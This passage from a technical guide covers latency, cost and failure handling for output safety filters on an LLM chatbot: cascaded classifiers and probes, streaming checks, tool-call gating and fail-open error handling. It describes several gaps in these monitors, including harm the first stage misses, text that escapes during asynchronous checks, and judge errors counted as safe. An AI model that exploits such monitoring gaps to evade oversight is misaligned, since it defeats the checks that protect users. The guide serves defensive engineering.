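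Queueing also magnifies the slowdown from batch-invariant kernels. With LMSYS's average slowdown of 34%, a 30-millisecond check would take 40 milliseconds. At 20 requests a second, the machine's load would rise from 60% to 80%, and the average delay would rise from 75 milliseconds to about 205.

Real servers process several requests together, so the formula is only a guide. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 Nemotron Safety Guard Multilingual 8B V1 NIM Performance* gives measurements for an 8-billion-parameter guard model on an A100 graphics processor. The inputs were 500 tokens long, and the model replied with about 10 tokens. The last column is the number of requests in progress divided by the average delay.

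| Requests in progress | Average delay | Requests finished per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 136 ms | 7 |
| 5 | 272 ms | 18 |
| 25 | 958 ms | 26 |
| 100 | 3,562 ms | 28 |

Increasing the number of simultaneous requests from one to five doubles the delay but multiplies throughput by two and a half, because the processor handles the requests as a batch. Increasing it from 25 to 100 raises throughput by only 8% and nearly quadruples the delay. At the shop's average traffic, the delay with this set-up would already exceed 100 milliseconds, and at two and a half times that traffic it would be several seconds.

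### Measured speeds

The table compares published delays, which were measured on different texts and machines. Wen and colleagues' delays are for checking a policy against records that average about nine agent actions.

| Check | Delay | Conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on text patterns | 0.24 ms mean, 0.40 ms p99 | One thread, no other load | *Autonomous Topology Mutation* |
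| PolicyGuard-4B | 22.5 ms mean | H100 graphics processor | Wen and colleagues |
| ShieldGemma, 27 billion parameters | 45 ms mean | H100 | Wen and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 95 ms median | Uber's own servers | Pal and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 165 ms mean | H100 | Wen and colleagues |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters, as a judge | 305 ms mean | H100 | Wen and colleagues |
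| Gemini 1.5 Pro as a judge | 596 ms mean | Rented over the internet | Wen and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4 as a judge | 1,238 ms mean | Rented over the internet | Wen and colleagues |

Llama Guard 3 took 165 milliseconds here but 29 in *RealGuard*, so speeds from different tests are only a rough guide. *Safety Beyond the Interface* cites a range of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for guard models.

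A model's size is also an unreliable guide to its speed. In tests by Wen and colleagues, the 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 took 71 milliseconds and the 12-billion-parameter version took 51. The number of tokens the filter writes usually matters more. NVIDIA's guard took 48 milliseconds to produce its first token, 136 milliseconds to finish an output of about 10 tokens, and 5.5 seconds to write about 500. A filter that returns one score from a single pass avoids most of that time. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) reports that guards that check a reply during generation can take under 10 milliseconds per decision.

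A tight budget can force a team to accept more missed harm. Pal and colleagues found that rented models could not consistently meet the target because of network and serving delays, then compared five models that Uber could run itself. The fastest, Qwen2.5-3B, had a median delay of 81 milliseconds but approved only 49% to 67% of legitimate requests. Uber chose Qwen3-30B-A3B, which approved 99% to 100% of them. That model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token.

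It also approved 15% of a set of generic attacks. A related model, Qwen3-VL-30B, approved only 7% of them and blocked slightly more legitimate requests, but Uber's time budget ruled it out because it took 150 milliseconds. Even the chosen model is close to the limit, since its median is 95 milliseconds and the limit is 100 milliseconds at the 90th percentile.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* is a more controlled comparison. The benchmarking company partnered with NVIDIA, whose guard models are among those compared, but says it did the analysis independently. It timed each model on the same 450 prompts, using B200-class graphics processors, which are newer than the H100. It sent one request at a time and discarded 20 warm-up requests.

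This method works for ranking models but not for choosing a p99 budget, because it gives average times that exclude queueing and, for most models, network delay. OpenAI's moderation model is available only over the internet, so its times include network delay and are not directly comparable with the others. The test also covered only prompts, while an output filter may have to read both the customer's question and a long reply, which takes more processing.

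LLM judges are much slower. Even the fastest in the comparison by Li, Huang and colleagues took a median of 3.9 seconds for requests, so the shop's 5-second budget for large refunds is unrealistic for many judges. Since a refund may take days to reach the customer's account, the shop could raise the budget to 30 seconds with little inconvenience to the customer. It would tell the customer that it is processing the refund, and the conversation could continue in the meantime.

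### How a cascade saves computation

A cascade uses a cheap check on every output and an expensive one only on the outputs that the cheap check flags. If the checks cost *c*₁ and *c*₂ per output, and the first passes on a share *e*, the average cost is

$$C=c_1+e\,c_2$$

The first stage can raise many false alarms, because the second stage can still allow what the first one flags. So a small, inaccurate model may be good enough for the first stage, as long as it rarely misses anything harmful.

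*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic developed such a system to stop Claude from giving out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system used one filter for the user's prompt and a smaller one that read only the model's output. The researchers began by replacing both with an exchange classifier, a guard model that reads the output together with the conversation that led to it. This helps because some harmful answers look innocent without the question.

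The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the earlier system because it ran the larger model on outputs as well as prompts. Cunningham and colleagues therefore put a smaller exchange classifier in front of it that used about a third as much compute. They set the smaller classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of harmful examples from internal tests, and it sent about 10% of traffic to the larger one.

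If the second stage uses one unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1, or about 0.43 units. The first stage accounts for 77% of this, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Passing less traffic to the second stage therefore can't save much more. Passing on 5% instead of 10% would cut the total by only 12%, while halving the first stage's compute would cut it by 38%.

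The complete system used 5.4 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but the cascade produced only part of that saving. A newer model and software improvements had already cut the second stage's computation by a factor of 3. Multiplying that by the cascade's expected saving (1/0.43, or 2.3) would give a factor of 6.9, not 5.4. Rounding in the published inputs may explain some of the difference.

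To reduce the compute used by the first stage, Anthropic replaced it with a probe on the main model's activations. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Gemma 3, an open model. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model takes about 8 billion calculations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many as the 377,000 or so needed for a probe on all layers of the 27-billion-parameter version.

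In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes on about 5.5% of them to a guard model based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The software then combines the raw scores of both:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{guard}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the guard model gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the guard model's score outweighs the probe's alarm. In tests on stored examples, using both scores worked better than using either alone. The probe's scores were less correlated with the guard model's than two guard models' scores were with each other, so the probe and guard model made more independent errors. Yang compared rules with LLM judges and found a similar benefit from combining different kinds of check.

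The table gives the results for each stage of development. Computation is relative to the earlier system.

| System | Computation | Refusals on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then guard model | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system therefore used about 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the first cascade. Its 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, during which the filter recorded decisions without enforcing them. The paper compares this rate with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues had reported. The drop from the table's 0.073% is much smaller, and the final system refused slightly more than the cascade it replaced. Testers found serious weaknesses at a lower rate in the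 final system (one in about 198,000 attempts) than in the first cascade (five in 569,000), but these counts are too small to rank the two reliably.

How much compute a cascade saves depends on the traffic. On a set of test exchanges, combining the probe with a guard model used 100 times less compute than running the guard model on every exchange. A system that sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage can't cut compute by more than a factor of about 18, because that stage alone uses 5.5% of the compute it would need for all traffic.

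### Google's cascade for Gemini

Google's two-threshold cascade calls a language model only for scores between the thresholds, while Anthropic's system sends everything above its threshold to the guard model, which can overrule the probe even on high scores. Google's approach makes fewer language model calls, but the system cannot correct the probe's highest-scoring false alarms.

Kramár and colleagues report that combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash produced a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. To save that much, the probe would have to pass only about 2% of prompts to Flash, assuming those prompts were of typical length. At the 8% used for another of their results, the cost would be about a twelfth of Flash's. The error estimates have wide margins, and the study covered only prompts about cyberattacks, so these figures don't apply directly to an output filter.

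A cascade can be more accurate than the language model in its second stage, because the language model also makes mistakes. If the probe is almost always right about the easiest 92% of prompts, using its result for them avoids some of those mistakes. This benefit disappears if the probe gives wrong scores with high confidence on unfamiliar text, such as prompts much longer than its training examples, so a team should measure the probe's errors on long texts separately.

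### Delay in a cascade

Saving computation does not reduce delay by the same amount. In *Gate AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) report the speed of their company's detector of manipulated prompts, which sends about 10% of requests to a second stage.

| Measure | Delay |
|---|---|
| Median | 53 ms |
| 90th percentile | 60 ms |
| 95th percentile | 571 ms |
| 99th percentile | 612 ms |
| Mean | 104 ms |

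If every request went through both stages, the mean would be around 570 milliseconds, so the cascade reduces the mean by about 80%. It hardly changes the p99, because the slowest 1% of requests are among the 10% that go to the second stage. The second stage determines the p99 whenever the first sends it more than 1% of traffic. That would include Anthropic's system, at 5.5%, and Google's, at 8%, if their second stages are much slower than the first and the output has to wait for them.

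The shop could meet a 100-millisecond p99 budget by sending only 0.5% of replies to the second stage. But if that stage were a judge that took 4 seconds, 4,900 customers a day would wait that long, and the p99 would not show it. The shop therefore also needs a maximum delay. Any filter that reaches it has to stop without a decision, and the system then follows its rule for failures.

The second stage also has its own queue. Suppose it is busy 40% of the time when the first stage passes on 5% of outputs. If that share rises to 10%, the second stage will be busy 80% of the time and its average delay will triple, even if total traffic hasn't changed. An attack or a new product whose name resembles a banned word could cause this. The shop should monitor the share of outputs passed on and keep spare capacity for the second stage.

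A cascade also takes more work to maintain. Pal and colleagues tested a design in which a fast comparison with stored examples settled the clear cases and a language model decided the rest. The design was accurate, but Uber would have had to maintain both the stored examples and the model for every agent. The company chose a single model that was fast enough to check everything.

### Harm that the first stage misses

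The second stage checks only the outputs that the first stage flags. If the first stage flags 95 of the shop's 100 harmful outputs a day, and the second refuses 90% of those, the cascade stops about 86. Even a perfect second stage could stop only 95. A lower threshold on the first stage would catch more harmful outputs, but it would also send more harmless ones to the second stage, increasing cost and delay.

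Random checks rarely find these misses. If the first stage allows 950,000 outputs a day and five of them are harmful, a random sample of 1,000 a day would find one about every 190 days. The shop would learn more by running known harmful outputs through the first stage alone and measuring how many it flags. It could also send some outputs that scored just below the threshold to the second stage after delivery. This would take little extra computing and would find harmful outputs that narrowly passed, but not those the first stage scored as clearly safe.

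### Testing with the filter on

The best test of a budget is to replay recorded traffic through the complete system, first without the filter and then with it. The shop should keep the original mix of text lengths, use its production settings, and include both busy and quiet periods. It should record the filter's delay for each request as well as the total, because subtracting one run's p99 from the other's does not give the p99 of the filter's delay. Different requests may be slow in the two runs.

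The test has to send requests at a fixed rate, whether or not the earlier ones have finished. NVIDIA's measurements instead kept a fixed number of requests in progress, which is useful for finding a machine's capacity but can hide a queue. With 25 in progress, the test program sends a new request only when an old one finishes, so it slows down whenever the server does. Real customers send requests without waiting for other customers' requests to finish. If 30 requests arrive each second and the machine can finish only 26, the queue grows by four every second, and after a minute a new request waits about nine seconds.

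The shop can raise the rate in steps until the p99 exceeds the budget, then plan to run well below that rate. For a cascade, it should repeat the test with two or three times the usual share of flagged outputs. It should also test a server that has just restarted. Artificial Analysis discarded its warm-up requests, and Goehausen and Sousa left out cold starts and sudden bursts of traffic, so their results omit conditions that customers will experience.

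Estimating a p99 reliably requires a large sample. In a test of 450 requests, only four or five are slower than the 99th percentile, so one unusual delay can change the estimate a lot. With 100,000 requests, about 1,000 are slower, so the estimate is much steadier. The shop receives 100,000 replies in about two and a half hours.

The test should also measure the main model's speed, especially if the two share machines. In NVIDIA's tests, throughput fell from 112.9 to 98.7 tokens a second, or about 13%, as the company added checks. The shop should repeat the whole test after any change to the filter's model, policy or hardware. A longer policy, for example, gives a judge more text to process on every call unless the server caches it.

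## Checking text while the model is still writing

Most chat products show a reply word by word as the model writes it. If a filter waits for the finished reply, the customer sees nothing until the model stops. The shop's 100-millisecond budget covers only the time the filter adds, so it doesn't include this wait. A streaming filter checks the reply in pieces as the model writes, so the customer can start reading sooner.

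### Four ways to release a reply

The simplest method is to hold the whole reply and check it once at the end. Another is to pause the model after each piece, check the piece, release it and let the model continue. The filter can also check each piece while the model writes the next, and the software releases each piece once the filter clears it. The fastest method is to show text immediately, check it in the background and retract it if the filter refuses it.

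Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, present a 4-billion-parameter guard model for overlapped checking and give formulas for the total time. For a reply of *N* tokens in *M* pieces, written at *v* tokens a second, with *D* seconds per check, they are

$$T_{\text{hold}} = \frac{N}{v} + D$$

$$T_{\text{pause}} = \frac{N}{v} + MD$$

$$T_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{N}{v} + (M-1)\max\left(0,\ D-\frac{N/M}{v}\right) + D$$

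Their average reply had 160 tokens in 16 pieces, and a check took 36 milliseconds on average. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens a second and takes 3.2 seconds to write the reply. One check at the end brings the total to 3.24 seconds, while pausing to check each of the 16 pieces brings it to 3.78 seconds. If the model keeps writing during each check, the check finishes well before the next 10-token piece is ready, since each piece takes 200 milliseconds to write. Only the last check adds delay, so the total is again 3.24 seconds.

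| Method | What the reader sees | First text | Whole reply | Harmful text that can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold everything | Nothing, then the whole reply | 3.24 s | 3.24 s | None, if the filter flags the reply |
| Pause after each piece | A new phrase every 0.24 s | 0.24 s | 3.78 s | Earlier pieces that looked safe on their own |
| Overlap | A new phrase every 0.2 s | 0.24 s | 3.24 s | Earlier pieces that looked safe on their own |
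| Release at once | Single words, which may later disappear | 0.02 s | 3.20 s | Earlier pieces, the flagged piece and anything the model writes during the check |

With these figures, releasing text immediately would expose the 10 tokens of the flagged piece and about two more. If the judge took 4 seconds, the model would write another 200 tokens before the verdict arrived.

A customer who reads four words a second needs about 30 seconds to read 160 tokens, so they probably wouldn't notice the extra half second from pausing. A 3.24-second wait for the first word is much more noticeable, and it grows with the length of the reply.

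When the model writes pieces faster than the filter can check them, overlapped checking falls behind and the delay grows. With 10-token pieces and 36-millisecond checks, this happens above 10/0.036, or about 278 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, the formula gives 107 milliseconds of added delay, close to the 102.5 milliseconds that Yu and colleagues report from simulated replays. Pausing the model for each check would add 576 milliseconds.

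The formula uses the average time per check, so it doesn't show occasional slow checks. If each check independently had a 1% chance of taking longer than 200 milliseconds, about 15% of 16-piece replies would stall at least once. The shop therefore needs separate time budgets for the wait before the first piece and the longest gap between pieces.

Running checks while the model writes hides the delay but does not reduce the work. The shop's 980,000 daily replies would need 15.7 million checks, or about 181 a second. If each check takes 36 milliseconds and each machine runs one at a time, those checks would fully occupy between six and seven machines. One check per reply at the same speed would occupy less than half of one machine. Splitting replies into longer pieces reduces the number of checks, but the customer then waits longer for the first piece.

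### Why part of a reply is harder to judge

Unlike a filter that checks the whole reply, a streaming filter has to judge a sentence before the model has finished it, and the ending can change the meaning. "You can keep the shoes and have a full refund" is a promise the shop may not want to make, but the reply might continue "if they arrived damaged". Conversely, "The other customer at that address is" discloses no name yet, but most continuations would.

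Checking a reply in pieces also makes false alarms more likely, because a single mistaken flag stops the whole reply. If each of 16 checks wrongly flags a safe reply 0.5% of the time, and the errors are independent, the filter stops 7.7% of safe replies.

A filter trained only on finished replies has had little exposure to unfinished ones, so developers need suitably labelled examples of partial text. One method labels every part of a harmful reply "harmful". According to *Predict, Don't React*, this wrongly marks harmless openings such as "The" or "This" as unsafe. Another method marks the point where the text first becomes harmful and labels everything before it safe. SentGuard's training data follows this approach, with examples from just before that point and from the next few pieces of text.

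*Predict, Don't React* instead trains its filter, StreamGuard, to forecast harm. For each partial reply, four language models write four continuations each, and a guard model scores the 16 completed replies for harm from 0 to 1. The training target is the average:

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=1}^{16} s_k$$

If 12 of the 16 continuations disclose a customer's name and score 1, and the other four score 0, the target is the average, 0.75. StreamGuard learns to predict this number, so it doesn't have to generate continuations at run time. It can stop "The other customer at that address is" before the name appears, but it may also stop a reply that would have ended harmlessly.

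### Detection and false alarms

Yu and colleagues tested filters on five sets of replies, showing them each reply piece by piece. The table gives unweighted averages over the five sets. A safe reply counts as a false alarm if the filter flags it at any point.

| Filter | Harmful replies flagged within two pieces | Safe replies flagged at any piece | F1 on whole replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% | 88.7 |
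| WildGuard | 80.1% | 22.3% | 88.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen, 8 billion parameters | 77.9% | 18.5% | 88.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 73.7% | 22.9% | 81.9 |
| GPT-5.5, as a judge | 66.3% | 17.8% | 86.1 |

SentGuard, WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen perform almost equally on whole replies, but on partial replies WildGuard and Qwen3Guard-Gen raise more than twice as many false alarms as SentGuard. A good score on finished text is therefore a poor guide to how a filter will perform on a stream. Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version built to score every token, flagged 69.6% of harmful replies within two pieces and raised false alarms on 9.3% of safe ones.

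Training on partial replies accounts for much of SentGuard's advantage. On WildGuardTest, one of the five sets, the full version flagged 89% of harmful replies within two pieces, while a version trained only on whole replies flagged 61%. The underlying model's size made almost no difference on another set, where versions with 3 billion and 30 billion parameters both flagged about 90%.

SentGuard reached a decision after 5% to 27% of a harmful reply's tokens, depending on the test set. Stopping there saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per reply. With only 100 harmful outputs a day, the shop would save little computation, so the main benefit is that the model writes less of each harmful reply.

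These results probably make early detection look easier than it is. A flag counts as a success even if the reply doesn't yet contain anything harmful, and the filter also reads the user's question, which may reveal the harm. The paper's "sentences" also end at commas, so "within two sentences" means roughly the first 20 tokens of the average reply. False alarms are a bigger worry for the shop. At a rate of 7.4%, the filter would stop about 73,000 safe replies a day, although some of the test sets include safe replies chosen because they look harmful, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

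*Predict, Don't React* tested whether filters stop harmful text in time, using 813 harmful replies in which people had marked where the harm begins. StreamGuard's 8-billion-parameter version stopped 92.6% by the end of the first harmful sentence and 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream at the same size stopped 89.9% by that point and 2.2% later, and missed 7.9%. On safe replies that resemble harmful ones, the false-alarm rate was 4.5% for StreamGuard and 4.6% for Qwen3Guard-Stream. But in 91% of the test replies the harm was in the first sentence, so the test provides little evidence about long replies that turn harmful near the end.

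Both filters score every token, and the test stops a reply only after two unsafe scores in a row. This prevents a single stray score from stopping a reply, but it lets one more token through before the filter acts. Training StreamGuard on the highest of the 16 scores instead of their average raised the share stopped in time to 95.1%, but also raised false alarms from 4.5% to 6.8%.

### Keeping pace with the model

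When software releases tokens immediately, the number that escape depends on how fast the filter is relative to the model. *Predict, Don't React* expresses this as a ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{\text{time per check}}{\text{time per token}}$$

$$\text{extra tokens} = \max(0,\ \lceil\rho\rceil - 1)$$

The brackets around *ρ* mean rounding up. StreamGuard's largest version took 9.5 milliseconds per check. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, so *ρ* was 0.97. The 70-billion-parameter model took 99.2 milliseconds per token, so *ρ* was 0.10. In both cases, the decision arrives before the next token on average. A filter that took 25 milliseconds per check with the smaller model would have a *ρ* of 2.55 and let two more tokens through.

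A ratio of 0.97 leaves almost no margin, because a check only 4% slower than average would let another token reach the reader. StreamGuard's smallest Llama version, with 1 billion parameters, has a ratio of 0.33 with the same model. It stopped about as much harmful text in time (92.9%) but raised more false alarms (6.3%). The formula also counts only tokens that reach the reader during the check, not the words that caused the flag, which the reader has already seen.

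For SentGuard, the comparable figure is the time per check divided by the time per piece. At 50 tokens a second, this is 36/200, or 0.18, so a check could take five times as long without delaying the text. Checking every token gives the earliest warning but uses far more computation. Running an 8-billion-parameter filter on every token of an 8-billion-parameter model roughly doubles the computation.

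### Where to cut the text

A streaming filter's decision can depend on where the software cuts the text. The filter may block a piece that ends after "You can keep the shoes and have a full refund" but allow one that continues with "if they arrived damaged". Some software runs the filter at regular time intervals on whatever text has arrived, so the cuts move when the model slows down. The same reply could then pass or fail depending on how busy the system is, even if the filter always gives the same decision on the same piece.

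For the filter to be repeatable, the cut points must depend only on the text. Yu and colleagues prepare training examples with a text pattern that ends a piece at each comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark. This gives the same cuts every time, but the pattern doesn't treat decimal numbers, web addresses or code differently. It would cut "We have refunded £1,249.50 to your card." into "We have refunded £1,", "249." and "50 to your card." The first piece would give the wrong amount both to a filter that compares refunds with the order and to the customer.

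Providers' settings can also change where the text is split for checking. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) describes a setting for agents on Amazon's cloud platform that controls how often the filter runs, which is every 50 characters by default. In an example with the interval set to three characters, the phrase "I am an Agent" arrives as "I am", " an", " Age" and "nt". The interval is a minimum, so some pieces have four characters. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives an example for NeMo Guardrails with a chunk size of 200 tokens and 50 tokens of context carried over from earlier text. With so little context, the filter can miss harm that only becomes apparent across a long reply.

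The shop could cut the text at the end of each sentence, ignore punctuation inside numbers, and set a maximum of 40 tokens per piece for text without punctuation, such as a table. The last piece needs a check even if it has no full stop. For fixed rules, the software should also hold back any unfinished run of digits. Otherwise it could release the first eight digits of a card number before the sixteen-digit rule has enough text to match.

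The rule for cutting replies into pieces is part of the filter's version, so a repeat-run test should send saved replies through the same cutting code as customers' replies. Testing only whole replies would miss individual pieces whose decisions change between runs, and one changed decision is enough to stop a reply.

### Microsoft's and Amazon's streaming options

Both companies hold text back by default and offer immediate release as an option. In its default mode, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. With the Asynchronous Filter option, it sends tokens immediately and checks them in the background. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, the service reports a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text and then stops the stream. This option was limited to approved customers, according to an older Microsoft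 page, *Content filtering*, but is now available to all customers.

A thousand characters is about 250 tokens of English, or five seconds of writing at 50 tokens a second. A 160-token reply has about 640 characters, so a customer could receive all of it before the warning.

The service also sends messages showing how far the checks have got, which an application can easily misread. In one of Microsoft's examples, a user asks for song lyrics. One message marks characters 65 to 1,056 as safe in the hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence categories. The next reports protected text in the same characters and ends the stream. In both messages the "check_offset" field stays at 65, meaning the service has finished all its checks only up to that character. An application should therefore use this field, not early "safe" labels, to decide when to save or forward text.

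Amazon's Bedrock service has similar modes, described in AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. By default, it scans each chunk before release. In asynchronous mode, it sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones once it finds a problem. The documentation gives no limit on how much unchecked text can reach the reader. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, for example by replacing a phone number with a label, so it would be a poor choice for the shop when replies might contain personal data.

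### Retracting text

Microsoft recommends that applications using the asynchronous option remove offending text from the screen when the warning arrives. It suggests this option for internal development tools and creative writing, and the default setting for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. Removing the text doesn't help if a customer has already read or saved it. In five seconds, a customer could take a screenshot or read about 20 words, enough for a name and address. Removal also fails if the text has already gone out by email or another program has used it.

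A reply that the filter cuts off can mislead even if the visible text is harmless. Suppose a shop's chatbot is writing "You can return the shoes, but only if you haven't worn them" and the filter stops it after the comma. The customer reads a promise without its condition. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains that a reply cut short by the filter ends with the finish reason "content_filter". The shop's software should check for this value and replace the fragment with a stock message.

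The shop could choose a method for each reply using the information it already uses to sort outputs by risk. It could release answers about shoe sizes immediately, use overlapped checking for most other replies, and hold the whole reply when the model's input included customer records. Unless it holds the whole reply, it also needs a rule for what to do with text the user can already see if the filter fails partway through.

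### Tool calls have to be complete

The surrounding program should never run a tool call before the model has finished writing it. A model writes the arguments in order, so a refund that begins "amount: 3" could become £3, £30 or £3,000. The argument that determines whether the call is acceptable may also come last. A £30 refund looks acceptable until the model adds a card that isn't on the order.

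Most programs reject an unfinished call because its format is invalid, but some repair it by adding the missing brackets. This is useful for showing a draft on screen, but running a repaired command is dangerous because part of it may be missing. If the full call is "delete orders where status is test", the repaired version might contain only "delete orders", which would delete every order.

A filter can refuse a tool call as soon as the part it has seen breaks a rule, such as by naming a forbidden tool, but it must read the whole call before allowing it. The program must wait for that decision before acting, because it can't retract a payment as it might retract a sentence. Waiting for the full call usually adds little delay. A 40-token call takes 0.8 seconds to write at 50 tokens a second, and the software can use that time to fetch the account data the filter will need.

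The software should also hold any sentence that reports a completed action until the service responsible, such as a payment service, confirms it. For example, a model may write "I've refunded £620 to your card" in the same response as the refund call. If the shop streams that sentence immediately and the filter then refuses the call, the customer has received a false confirmation.

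## Deciding what happens when the filter fails

When a filter refuses a refund, the shop's software can act on that decision, but if the filter crashes or takes too long, there is no decision to act on. Unless somebody has planned for this, the result depends on how a programmer happened to write the error handling, and the refund can easily be allowed.

### How a missing decision becomes an "allow"

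The shop might call its LLM judge with a short program like this:

```
decision = "allow"
try:
    answer = ask_judge(policy, output, time_limit)
    if answer contains "refuse":
        decision = "refuse"
on any error:
    write the error to the log
return decision
```

The program passes any test in which the judge answers properly. But it starts with "allow" and changes that only when it finds the word "refuse", so each of these failures lets the output through:

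| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| Timeout | The program logs an error and returns "allow" |
| Crash or lost connection | The program logs an error and returns "allow" |
| Overload | The server turns the call away, and the program logs an error and returns "allow" |
| Unreadable answer | The text breaks off before the verdict, so it doesn't contain "refuse" |
| Unknown label | The judge writes "block" or "deny" instead of "refuse" |
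| Missing policy file | The judge receives an empty policy and finds nothing forbidden |
| Shortened input | The judge approves the part of the output it received |
| Outage halfway through a reply | The filter checks the first pieces, and the program allows the rest |

Unlike timeouts, crashes and overload, an unreadable answer or an unknown label leaves no error in the log. Neither does an empty policy, because the judge still returns a valid "allow".

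A safer program starts without a decision:

```
decision = "undecided"
try:
    policy = load_policy(expected_version)
    answer = ask_judge(policy, output, time_limit)
    if answer is exactly "allow", "refuse" or "escalate":
        decision = answer
on any error:
    write the error to the log
if decision is "undecided":
    decision = failure_rule(risk_level)
return decision
```

When the shop's filter loads its policy, it has to raise an error if the file is missing, empty or the wrong version. The shop's choice about how to handle failures is now in one place, where someone can read and test it. The log should also record "undecided" separately from "refuse", because otherwise an outage will look like a surge in fraud.

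This program can crash too, and then it returns nothing. The last safeguard for large refunds is therefore the payment service, which blocks any that lack an approval.

### Judge errors counted as safe

Research code can contain the same fault. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to judge whether other models' answers were harmful. To measure the judge's consistency, they had it grade the same saved answers five times and took the majority verdict. The five verdicts agreed in 98.67% of cases. But the script recorded any failed call to the judge as "safe" and did not save the number of failures. The paper acknowledges that this could make the models look safer than they are.

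Occasional failures would rarely change the majority vote. If 1% of calls failed at random, an answer that the judge always classifies as harmful would count as safe only if at least three of its five calls failed, which has a probability of about one in 100,000. But some failures recur whenever the judge receives the same text. If all five calls failed, the answer would count as unanimously safe, and the judge would also look more consistent.

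Latif and colleagues handled errors differently in other parts of the study. During training, the scoring program retried failed calls up to four times and then assigned the worst grade, so a model earned nothing for an answer the judge hadn't graded. In a supplementary comparison of judges, they excluded ungraded answers.

Counting missing answers as safe can change a result considerably. One model in the study, VibeThinker-3B, gave a final answer to only 765 of 1,200 harmful prompts, and 140 of those answers (18.3%) were unsafe. Dividing by all 1,200 prompts would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7%, but according to the paper, a missing answer is not a refusal.

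The study's training and testing programs also cut long texts to their first 4,000 and last 2,000 characters before judging them. The judge could therefore approve an answer without receiving a harmful passage in the middle, and the programs would report no error. A filter with a length limit should treat any output over the limit as undecided, or check it in overlapping parts.

### What existing filters do by default

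*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a filter that blocks on every error. The filter (a different system from PolicyGuard-4B) screens prompts rather than outputs, looking for passwords, personal data and company secrets before a coding assistant's model receives them. It blocks a prompt if its own language model takes longer than 10 seconds (the default limit), if the service returns an error, or if the answer is not valid JSON (a standard data format) or contains a decision the filter does not recognize. Park and colleagues argue that a leak cannot be undone, while a wrongly blocked prompt only inconveniences a developer.

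This approach is practical only if failures are rare. In the main test, 93 of 927 answers (10%) were not valid JSON. The test program used a less strict method to recover decisions from them, and the filter wrongly blocked 3% of harmless prompts. If it had blocked all 93, and they were spread evenly across harmful and harmless prompts, it would have wrongly blocked about 13% of harmless prompts.

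The rate of unreadable answers depends heavily on the model. With the same policy, Ministral 8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 always returned valid JSON, while Llama 3.1 8B did so 84.5% of the time. But Ministral and Haiku caught fewer of the sensitive prompts than the main model, so a team has to measure both formatting and detection.

Forgiving methods can also misread the filter's answer. A program that searches for the word "allow" will find it in "I cannot allow this". It is safer to accept a few known variations, such as extra text around a valid JSON object, and treat everything else as undecided.

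The rule gates that Reddy and colleagues tested on airline bookings have the opposite default. If a gate's code raises an error, the software records it and lets the call through, so that bugs in the gates don't create new false blocks. That is reasonable in an experiment on a simulated airline, where a wrong cancellation has no real consequences. But in the shop, a rule that crashed on a missing field would let through every refund whose record lacked that field.

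Mend's *Error handling*, the documentation for a library that adds checks to language model applications, describes a setting that controls whether a request continues or stops when a check can't run. By default, the request can continue, and the result then contains `execution_failed=True` and `enforcement_triggered=False`. An application that reads only `enforcement_triggered` can't distinguish a check that couldn't run from one that found no problem. One listed cause is an invalid model name, which would presumably make the check fail on every request while the application appeared to work normally.

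In strict mode, the library raises an error, which the application has to turn into a refusal. If the application handles errors like the first program above, it still sends the output. Mend calls the default "fail-safe", but it is the opposite of the 1975 principle of fail-safe defaults, so operators should test what a setting does instead of relying on its name.

### How many outputs go undecided

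Suppose the shop's filter is available 99.9% of the time. Of the 1,000,000 outputs a day, 1,000 get no decision: about 980 replies, 19 account changes and one large refund. If failures are random, those 1,000 would include, on average, 0.1 of the day's 100 harmful outputs. A working filter would have caught 90% of those, so failing open would let through one extra harmful output about every 11 days. The filter misses ten a day even when working, so the extra risk looks negligible.

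Real outages are less evenly spread. Availability of 99.9% allows 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month, and all of it could come at once. At average traffic, a single 43-minute outage would affect 30,000 outputs, including 30 large refunds. At two and a half times the average, it would affect 75,000 outputs, including 75 large refunds.

Each component the filter needs also lowers its availability. If the judge, the account database and the policy store are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all three are working 99.7% of the time. At a million outputs a day, that leaves about 3,000 undecided.

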